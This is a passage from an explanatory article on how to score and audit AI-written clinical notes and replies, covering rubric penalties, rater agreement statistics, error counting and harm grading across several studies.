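| Records a blood-pressure check in two weeks | +3 | yes | +3 |
| Reports an examination that the conversation does not support | −6 | yes | −6 |

The positive points add up to 25, and the note scores (8 + 4 + 3 − 6) / 25 = 0.36. If the note recorded the swelling but kept the invented examination, it would score 19 / 25 = 0.76. The points are a clinical judgement, so a physician who thought the swelling worth 5 points instead of 10 would give the original note 9 / 20 = 0.45.

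Negative points matter most when a text does several small things well and one important thing badly. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their company's own clinical assistant. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric (the set of scoring criteria) gives 10 points for an immediate instruction to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor, and takes away 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it scores (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12. If it had also given the dose, it would score 5 / 25 = 0.2, compared with 15 / 25 = 0.6 without the penalty.

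Scoring methods differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order of steps for a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. If one reply scores −0.12 and another scores 1, their average is 0.5 by the first method and 0.44 by the second. The second method is better where safety is at stake, because under the first a dangerous reply lowers the average no more than an empty one.

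*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade the AI answers that Google shows above its search results, and about 30% of those criteria were penalties, which describe content to avoid. A rubric without penalties handles invented findings poorly. On the four positive criteria alone, the cough note scores 15 / 25 = 0.6 and loses no points for reporting an examination that never took place. Adding a positive criterion, worth 6 points, for reporting only supported findings would lower the note's score to 15 / 31 = 0.48, but it would also give a blank page 6 / 31 = 0.19.

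Criteria also need precise wording. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on assessment in which vague criteria led raters to interpret them differently or rely on a general impression. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives a language model rules for drafting criteria that would work equally well for a human author. Each criterion should allow a yes-or-no answer and include the actual value, such as "cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" instead of "mentions the creatinine value". For decisions that affect safety, one criterion should check that a dangerous recommendation is absent, such as restarting lisinopril in the cough case.

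### Two rubrics for each of 823 encounters

A weakness of case-specific rubrics is that another clinician might have written different ones. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, measured how much this matters for visit notes. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real encounters and 87 synthetic, and each case had two rubrics by different clinicians. The notes came from Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, which employed or contracted four of the paper's authors and paid for the clinicians' work.

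For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five Hyperscribe notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, typically five. Every criterion began "Reward for", so the rubrics contained no penalties. A language model rated how fully a note met each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the note's overall score was the weighted average as a percentage. The team accepted a rubric only if, over three scoring runs, the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

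Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics. Shah and colleagues discarded every rubric that failed to separate the best note from the worst, which left 3,060, and used 1,646 in the study. They present a median gap of 82.9% between best and worst notes as evidence that the rubrics tell good notes from bad. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had kept only rubrics that separated those same two notes, and the clinicians had seen the notes before writing the criteria.

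Agreement between the two rubrics for a case is a fairer test, because the two rubric writers worked independently. Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of Hyperscribe, each of which produced ten notes per case, and ranked the ten notes by each rubric. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of note pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently, and runs from −1 to +1. They also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric per case.

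| Versions of the scribe | Median score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

Ten notes make 45 pairs. If no notes tie, a tau of 0.42 means that the two rubrics order 32 pairs alike and 13 differently, since (32 − 13) / 45 = 0.42. Rubrics from two clinicians who had read the same transcript therefore ordered nearly three pairs in ten differently. Most of this disagreement comes from what each clinician chose to reward, because repeated runs with the same rubric typically gave identical scores.

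Agreement between clinicians fell as the scribe improved. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since at least a quarter of the notes in the last three versions scored 100%, and a rubric cannot rank notes that all get full marks. They attribute the simultaneous rise in agreement with o3 partly to better rubrics from the model. This seems inconsistent with their count of 823 model-written rubrics, one per case, which suggests that the same rubrics scored all seven versions.

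An average over 823 cases can still be a good guide to whether a new version is better than the last, because individual clinicians' quirks partly cancel out. A verdict on one note from one clinician's rubric is much less dependable. The rubrics also took 919 hours of clinicians' time, about 18 minutes for each accepted one, and none can be used for new patients. They are therefore better suited to testing a product repeatedly on a fixed set of cases than to auditing a clinic's daily notes.

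### Evidence on format

Few studies compare rating formats on the same texts, and the most quoted comparison is hard to interpret. In the *QNOTE* study, 16 physicians rated 300 outpatient notes from 100 patients with type 2 diabetes, using both the 12-element QNOTE instrument and a single global rating. Agreement was 0.82 for QNOTE and 0.24 for the global rating.

The two figures are different statistics. The 0.82 is an intraclass correlation, which gives credit for near misses. The 0.24 is a Fleiss kappa, which counts only exact matches and then corrects for chance. Suppose that two raters give five notes the following marks:

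| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The raters give the same score on one note in five, which is what chance would produce, so the kappa is 0. But their scores never differ by more than one point, and the intraclass correlation is 0.8. The two statistics can therefore differ as much as they do for QNOTE even when they are calculated from the same scores.

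There are still reasons to expect item-by-item scoring to do better. Random errors on 12 elements partly cancel when the scores are added, while an error in a single global rating has nothing to offset it. The elements also give the rater a list of places to look. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, which used QNOTE for students' notes, lists the elements and the scoring rules. Raters judge one to four components per element as fully acceptable (100 points), partially acceptable (50), or unacceptable or missing (0), and average them within the element. One element is adverse drug reactions. It is blank in the cough note, which draws the rater's attention to where the lip swelling belongs. Another is physical findings, where a rater who had not read the transcript could give "Chest clear" full marks.

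In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment on answers to patients' questions. They took 100 real questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. Each physician rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, for up to six sentences per answer. Agreement is measured with Randolph's kappa, and the sentence ratings have two kappa values because the team combined them in two ways.

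| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A reader can check a single sentence for correctness, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Risks are difficult to score by sentence or by whole answer, because the rater has to think of a warning that isn't there. Similarly, a rater going through the cough note line by line would check "Chest clear on examination" against the transcript, but would have no line on which to mark the missing swelling.

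Part of the gain on correctness may come from the statistic. Randolph's kappa treats each category as equally likely to be chosen by chance, but nearly all the sentences were correct. If two raters ignored the text, marked 95% of sentences correct at random and put the rest in one other category, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of sentences. With three categories, chance agreement is set at 1/3, so their kappa would be (0.905 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.86.

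A second finding, which doesn't depend on kappa, is that answers written by physicians scored 0.99 for correctness when other physicians rated them sentence by sentence, but 0.78 when they rated them whole. The models' answers, rated whole, scored 0.92 and 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook the models' longer, more elaborate answers for more correct ones. This is a good reason to rate accuracy sentence by sentence, at least when the texts differ in length or polish.

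Sentence ratings took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer against 239. Bologna and colleagues recommend rating a sample of sentences, because scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six. Sampling is sensible for comparing systems but poorly suited to finding a dangerous error, because a random three sentences out of six will miss a single wrong dose half the time.

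The number of points on the scale also affects agreement. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCRIBE, which combines human ratings with automated metrics, simulated visits and ratings by language models. The researchers tried it on their own scribe, using recordings of 40 real visits. The human evaluators agreed on 53.8% of ratings, according to DHInsights' *AI scribes are everywhere in healthcare, but evaluating them is messy* (2025). Agreement changed when SCRIBE's five-point ratings were converted to three-point ones. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors by three commercial scribes, identifies SCRIBE as the only scribe evaluation framework to have tested its own scale for this effect.

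Merging points on a scale almost inevitably changes the measured agreement between raters. Suppose two physicians give five notes the marks 5 and 4, 4 and 5, 2 and 1, 3 and 3, and 4 and 3. They agree exactly on one note. If an analyst then merges 4 with 5 and 1 with 2, they agree on four, although their original marks are unchanged. Bologna and colleagues also merged their points this way, arguing that finer distinctions added variability and no value. That is probably right for relevance. For accuracy on the anchors of Jiang and colleagues, however, merging 1 and 2 erases the difference between an error that could directly harm the patient and one that poses no immediate danger. A designer who wants a three-point scale should define its points to preserve that difference, rather than merge five points afterwards.

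Raters still disagree when they score yes/no criteria. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on metabolic health in which narrow yes/no criteria made grading faster and more consistent. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements by 186 physicians and found a split in 22.5% of cases. The judgements covered 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, so criteria written for one case might produce less disagreement. Raters marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases.

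The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about those in between. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced slightly more disagreement, but the wording and length of the criteria and the length of the reply together explained only about 1% of the variation. Missing context or ambiguity in the conversation was a better predictor and more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Rewriting a criterion will not help when the rater lacks the information to apply it, for example when a recording doesn't make clear whether the doctor listened to the chest.

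### The total

Suppose two scribes write up the cough visit for a clinic that uses the PDQI-9. The first note is complete and well organised, but it gives the amlodipine dose as 50 mg when the doctor said 5 mg. Because everything else in the note is true, the rater gives it 2 for accurate and 5 for each of the other eight attributes. The second note is slightly wordy and plain but contains nothing misleading, and the rater gives it 4 for every attribute.

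The first note totals 8 × 5 + 2 = 42 out of 45, and the second totals 9 × 4 = 36, so the note with ten times the intended dose scores six points higher. Lowering its score for "accurate" to 1 would only reduce its total to 41.

Adding the scores makes a point count the same on every attribute, so good style can make up for a wrong dose. This is harmless only when all the items measure the same thing, as "brief" and "concise" do.

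Giving accuracy more weight corrects the ranking only if the weight is large. If accuracy counts w times as much as each other attribute, the first note scores 40 + 2w and the second 32 + 4w, so the second wins only when w is greater than 4. If the first note had earned a 3 for accurate, from a more lenient rater or for a lesser error, w would have to be greater than 8. Accuracy would then carry more than half of the total weight, and the total would reflect little else.

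Scores from an instrument with mixed formats, such as the PDSQI-9, can't simply be added up. A total would need a rule for how many points a "no" for stigmatizing is worth, and another for summaries where "synthesized" does not apply.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, an AI scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 across eight attributes, and clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The scribe scored higher on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and organization (4.67 against 3.89), but lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs of notes, the accuracy gap totals three points, which could come from trivial errors in three notes or a serious error in one. A clinic can't tell which from the total score or the accuracy average.

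### Minimums, vetoes and profiles

Setting a minimum score for each attribute prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. If a note must score at least 4 for accurate, the 42-point note fails and the 36-point note passes. A minimum of 4 for accurate and thorough would also have changed which product the hospital bought, because the summary that omitted the lip swelling scored 3 for thorough. The hospital has to choose carefully which attributes get a minimum, though, because a minimum of 4 on every attribute would reject both products. The other product scored 1 for cited.

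Minimums also make the decision sensitive to small differences between raters, so a borderline note can pass with one physician and fail with another. This gets worse as minimums are added. If a good note has a 95% chance of clearing each of nine minimums, and the chances are independent, it clears all nine only 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. Real marks tend to rise and fall together, so fewer good notes would fail than in this example, but the risk is a reason to set minimums for only two or three attributes. The minimums have to apply to each note, not to a scribe's average.

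Some benchmarks require an answer to meet a minimum number of criteria. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. This screens out thin answers, but an answer can meet ten criteria and still miss the most important one. *InclusionMed* describes a stricter benchmark, PhysicianBench, in which a model must pass every checkpoint in a case. Passing some checkpoints can't make up for failing another, but a model that misses one checkpoint gets the same result as a model that misses them all.

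A veto item is a single yes/no question that overrides all other scores, such as whether the note contains an error that could harm the patient if someone acted on it. Bologna and colleagues used a strict version, marking a whole answer incorrect if any sentence in it was rated incorrect. Such a rule is harder on long texts. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an error, a 10-sentence note fails about 10% of the time and a 40-sentence note about 33% of the time. Limiting the veto to dangerous errors helps, but raters then need a way to grade how much harm an error could do. The veto also works only if the rater notices the error. A rater who misses a wrong dose will answer no, and the note will keep its score.

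Points earned elsewhere can offset a heavy penalty, so it does not work as a veto. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) scores summaries of medical evidence with rubrics that physicians have not finished reviewing. It deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, deliberately more than the 5 it awards for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. But an answer can earn up to 12 points before deductions, so one that earned them all and fabricated a citation would still score (12 − 6) / 12 = 0.5.

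The last alternative is to report a profile, with a separate score for each attribute and no total. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated models' reasoning about rare diseases on seven dimensions as more and more clues were removed from each case. With the fewest clues, diagnostic precision fell to 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o mini still scored 0.881 for communication. A reader given only the average of the two, 0.667, would think the explanations were moderately good, when physicians had rated them as clear and confident but often wrong.

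A hospital that compares two scribes by their profiles still has to choose one, and if each scores better on some attributes, staff will weigh the attributes informally, perhaps differently at each meeting. A profile made of averages can also hide the same failures as a total. Zhang and colleagues scored 30 models on 17,688 criteria drawn from the records of 405 cancer patients, and reported five dimensions separately. The models' overall averages for adherence to safety requirements ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, but on tumour staging the typical model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of cases. This is possible because a case usually has several safety criteria. A model that breaks one of five in every case averages 80 but has a violation rate of 100%. A scribe's profile should therefore report both the average for each attribute and the share of notes that fell below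 the minimum.

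## How are errors counted and their danger graded?

With some instruments, readers only find errors and judge how dangerous each one is, the two tasks that a veto on dangerous errors depends on. They mark each error where it occurs, sort it by type and grade the harm it could do, instead of scoring the text for accuracy or thoroughness. Anyone who doubts the result can then check the marked sentence, which isn't possible with an accuracy score of 3.

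Checking each line of the cough note against the transcript reveals the invented chest examination but not the missing lip swelling. Readers therefore also need to check each sentence of the transcript against the note.

### The CREOLA procedure

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, carried out both passes on what they believed was the largest set of model-written notes yet checked by hand. They call their platform CREOLA. All seven authors worked for TORTUS, a London company with its own product for writing clinical notes, so the company was testing its own prompts. The procedure had five steps.

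1. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, in batches of 25. The team changed the prompt or the workflow between batches. Eighteen batches made 450 notes, with 12,999 sentences.
2. Two doctors read each note. Fifty doctors took part, for £5 a note, after training and a questionnaire that they had to answer correctly. To save them searching, the software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document.
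3. The doctors looked for evidence for each note sentence in the transcript, and marked the sentence as a hallucination if they found none. They also went through the 49,590 transcript sentences and marked an omission wherever a clinically relevant one was missing from the note.
4. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.
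5. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled any differences between the two doctors.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of individual errors, since 44% of hallucinations were major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

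The two error rates also have different denominators. The average transcript had 110 sentences, and a good note leaves out the greetings and small talk. If only a third of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the doctors would have found omissions in about 10% of the relevant ones.

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over 18 batches, some of them failed experiments, so it is not the rate of any one product. In one batch clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and in another the model tried to repair notes that already contained hallucinations and omissions.

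The procedure worked well as a tool for engineers. In one batch, the model first broke each transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. The doctors found 25 major hallucinations in this batch, compared with 4 in an earlier batch that used a structured prompt, and 47 major omissions, compared with 24. The team judged the increase too large for the fact-list method to be useful.

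The claim that the best batches beat human note-takers is weaker. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. They compare this with one of their best batches, which had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.4 major omissions per note. But the human figure includes omissions of every kind, and the batch also had 74 minor omissions. Counting both gives (10 + 74) / 25 = 3.4 per note, only a little below four. The batch written by clinicians is a fairer comparison because CREOLA's own annotators checked it. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

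### Severity and likelihood

CREOLA then grades danger with a risk matrix, a grid that combines how bad an error's consequences could be with how often the error occurs. Two authors scored the severity of the major errors on a five-level scale adapted from medical device assessment.

| Severity | One patient affected | Several patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (does not apply) | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
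| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience |
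| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience | (does not apply) |

An error is called major if it could change diagnosis or management, but its severity is graded major only if it could kill or permanently incapacitate one patient. Leaving out the lip swelling is major in both senses, because the swelling could close the patient's airway.

It is hard to judge from a single note how many patients an error could affect. A doctor who forgets to write down one patient's swelling puts one patient at risk, but an AI scribe that tends to drop side effects patients mention in passing will do so in every clinic that uses it, which raises the severity grade of the same omission to catastrophic.

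Likelihood in CREOLA is the share of notes that contain the error, from "very low" (less than 1%) to "very high" (more than 90%). A batch of 25 notes is too small to establish the lower end, because a single occurrence is already 4%. If an error never occurs in 25 notes, its true rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence), since 0.89²⁵ is about 0.05. A team would need about 300 notes without the error to show that it occurs in fewer than 1%. One of the best batches had no major omissions, which is encouraging but compatible with a major omission in one note out of ten.

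Likelihood in this sense also differs from the chance that a patient comes to harm, which depends on whether the error survives the doctor's review and whether someone acts on it. TORTUS assumes the worst case, in which the clinician corrects nothing and later readers act on the error without question. This rule is cautious and spares graders from guessing how attentive doctors are, but it treats errors alike even when some are much easier to catch than others. A pharmacist would probably query a prescription for 50 mg of amlodipine, ten times the intended dose, but no later reader could tell that a note leaves out the patient's swollen lips.

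### Harm scores for discharge summaries

Other researchers have asked practising physicians to grade potential harm directly. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians compared physician-written and model-written narratives of the same 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, without knowing which was which. Two reviewers checked each narrative for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and scored the potential harm of each error and of the narrative as a whole from 0 to 7.

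The scale is an adaptation of one from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, list its levels:

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | no harm |
| 1 | emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | additional treatment |
| 3 | temporary harm |
| 4 | permanent harm, including lifelong injury or greater susceptibility to disease |
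| 5 | lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | severe permanent harm |
| 7 | death |

Levels 4 and 5 overlap, since both cover lifelong injury.

| | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Mean harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Errors scoring 4 or more | 6 | 5 |
| Mean harm score per narrative | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Narratives scoring 4 or more | 1 | 0 |

The mean harm per error is almost identical, but it is a poor measure of safety because it ignores the number of errors and falls when trivial errors are added. A narrative with one potentially fatal error averages 7, and adding nine harmless errors lowers the average to 0.7.

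The score for the whole narrative avoids that problem, and by this measure the model's narratives were worse by half a point, at the harmless end of a seven-point scale. But this mean, like a scribe's average accuracy score, can hide a rare, dangerous error.

The physicians' narratives contained five errors that scored 4 or more, yet none of these narratives scored 4 overall. At least one narrative must therefore have contained an error with the potential for permanent harm and still received a milder overall grade. This could easily happen if only one of the two reviewers noticed the error and the analysts then averaged their overall scores. A hospital that looked only at the overall grades would conclude that no physician had written a dangerous narrative. It would do better to count the serious errors. However, 100 stays are too few to compare those counts, so six against five is no evidence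 of a difference in either direction.

The excess of omissions persists in newer models. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, GPT-5.1 made 2.31 errors per ward-round record for patients with acute poisoning, and physicians made 1.38. Omissions accounted for most of the gap (1.45 against 0.68), while fabrications were about equally rare (0.24 against 0.28).

### Emergency summaries and the effect of redaction

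Williams and colleagues applied the harm scale to GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Two trainee emergency physicians checked each summary against the original note, and one senior physician then graded the errors. The mean score was 0.57, and three errors scored 4 or more.

About a third of the summaries had no errors, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% an omission. To protect patients, the researchers blanked out identifying details in the notes, and the model sometimes filled the blanks, which accounts for 15 of the 48 hallucinations they list. This also caused the most dangerous error in the study, with a score of 6, in which the model filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. A hospital would not normally blank out its own notes before summarising them, so the hallucination rate in practice might be lower. But real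 notes also have gaps, and a model that invents text to fill them is a hazard.

### Drafted replies to patients

The most dangerous mistake in a reply to a patient can be misjudging how urgent the problem is. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 simulated messages from cancer patients, which an oncologist had edited to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists each rated and edited 26 drafts, for 156 ratings in total. In 11 of these (7.1%), the physician thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%), a risk of death.

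These are percentages of ratings, not of drafts. Two physicians rated each of 56 drafts, and one physician rated each of the other 44. The 11 severe ratings could cover from six to 11 drafts, depending on how many were pairs on the same draft, so between 6% and 11% of the drafts received at least one severe rating. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or what the patient should do about it, and few contained errors of medical knowledge.

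Chen and colleagues ran their study in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, tested newer systems in the same specialty. Six clinicians rated the quality of replies from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at an average of 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5, and drafts from Epic's own tool at 2.95. They rated quality and editing effort but not harm, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 7.1%. A quality score can't replace a harm figure, because a high score can hide a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose in a text that totals 42 out of 45.

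### Harm that happened and harm that a reader imagines

The scales these studies draw on come from incident reporting. Hospitals use AHRQ's harm scale to report patient safety events. On one form with the question *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, the reporter grades the expected effect on the patient's functional ability after the incident is discovered, allowing for treatment. CREOLA's worst-case rule instead assumes that nobody catches the error.

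The best-known index for medication errors is that of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), whose categories run from A to I. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, used a version with seven levels. On that version, the missing lip swelling could end up in almost any category, depending on what happened next:

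| What happens after the scribe omits the swelling | Category |
|---|---|
| The doctor notices and adds it before signing | Near miss (B) |
| A later doctor prescribes a related drug, and the woman takes it without ill effect | No harm (C) |
| Her lips swell again, and she recovers after treatment | Moderate harm (E) |
| Her airway closes and she dies | Sentinel event |

Someone filing a report knows which row applies, but a rater reading the draft has to give one grade that covers all the rows. The adapted AHRQ scale offers little help because "potential for" sets no minimum probability. It would allow one physician to score the omission 7 because the swelling can kill, and another to score it 3 because most patients would recover. Instructions could prevent this by asking raters to grade the worst outcome they would expect in, for example, one patient in a hundred, or to grade severity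 and probability separately.

Grading harm is difficult even after the event has happened. In *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, experienced raters who graded safety events on version 1.2 of the scale reached a kappa of only 0.58, and respondents had trouble telling moderate harm from the adjacent levels. Lee and colleagues gave nine written scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals and found a kappa of 0.21. The nurses largely agreed about an operation at the wrong site, which 203 of them put in the top category. They disagreed about a mislabelled specimen, which 110 called moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 a sentinel event. An error in a note is like a mislabelled specimen, because the harm depends on what somebody does with it later.

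Some researchers avoid the problem by treating safety as one more attribute. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* rates patient safety from 1 to 5, and the model's notes averaged 4.06, compared with 4.50 for physicians' notes. The score is easy to collect, but an average can't show whether a few of the notes were dangerous.

### A census of three AI scribes

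In August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and counted the errors in the resulting 565 notes. The consultations were mock or simulated visits and scenarios written by the team, with no real patients. Language models searched for errors and reviewed them, and clinicians checked small samples of the results. The team works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but it used none of the company's commercial products for the count and released its prompts and findings.

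The process had three stages. First, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, searched every note 12 times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. They produced 13,678 candidate errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to go forward. Second, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed these candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible case for doing so. Third, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, decided the cases where the two disagreed. The process upheld 618 candidates, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

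Many of the errors would matter to a patient. One note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Two of the scribes recorded physical examination findings for telephone consultations, in which the doctor could not have examined the patient.

The scribes had no patient records, so some errors might not occur in a hospital where they have those records. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

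In samples of the upheld errors, a physician among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. This is decent evidence that most of the 618 errors are real, though 33 is a small sample. But the team also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected. The clinicians weren't told which these were, and they called all 13 genuine errors. They rejected only one of the 46 items, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they saw. If not, they were applying a looser standard than the models, and 31.3% is too low.

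### The same candidates under two instructions

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the standard for upholding an error matters. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The new instruction was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

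| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Every row covers the same notes. Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.3% of the candidates with one instruction and 79.0% with the other. With the second instruction, it upheld every error that the full panel had upheld, plus 889 more. Changing the model had a smaller effect but still nearly doubled the share of notes with an error, from 27.8% to 54.8%. Although both figures are correct, a buyer told that 28% of notes contain an error would think very differently about these scribes from one told 97%.

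The experiment does not establish which standard is right. The lenient one seems too broad for a safety audit because it counts matters of documentation style as errors. The strict one will reject real errors whenever someone could argue for the note. It might well reject the invented chest examination, since a reviewer could argue that the doctor had examined the patient in silence.

Under the strict standard, the panel rejected candidate omissions more often than other candidate errors. It upheld 32.2% of candidate errors in doses and other values and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content, but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a fact is nearly always arguable, and the panel was instructed to decide arguable cases in the note's favour. The panel also did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared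 anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected for that reason.

As a result, omissions make up only 23.1% of the census's errors, compared with 90% in CREOLA and 54% to 86% in the published audits that Fox and colleagues cite. The census also has a larger share of serious errors. It defines an error as critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, which is close to CREOLA's definition of major. In the census, 77% of graded errors were critical, while 19% of CREOLA's errors were major. Differences between the scribes may explain part of this gap, but most of the census's trivial errors had dropped out before grading.

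### What an error rate leaves out

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure equals CREOLA's rate per sentence. CREOLA found 191 hallucinations in 450 notes, or 0.42 per note. If they fell at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one, so the same set of notes could have a rate of 1.47% or 35%, depending on whether sentences or notes are counted. The 35% is close to the census's 31.3% only by coincidence, because the census also counts omissions and rejects most of what its searches find.

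Studies differ as much in how they define errors as in the denominators they use. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues accepts the inference "cough possibly due to lisinopril", but CREOLA's annotators would have marked it as a hallucination about causes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which treating such inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. A positive test result that a summary reports as negative is a hallucination in CREOLA but an inaccuracy for Williams and colleagues, who reserve "hallucination" for information whose correct value is missing from the source.

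CREOLA counts any clinically relevant sentence that the note leaves out as an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts only missing information that the patient needs for safe and effective care. It reports no error rate because its authors found the errors too hard to label reliably. Omitting the rate is more honest than giving a precise percentage with no counting rule, but it leaves a hospital with nothing to compare.

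An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher says what it is a share of, what counted as an error, how the errors were sought and how much doubt was enough to dismiss one. Two rates that share a unit can at least be compared. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and in another pilot physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18%. Both counts are probably low, since Fox and colleagues used a strict panel and the other pilot relied on busy doctors to notice what was missing from their own notes.

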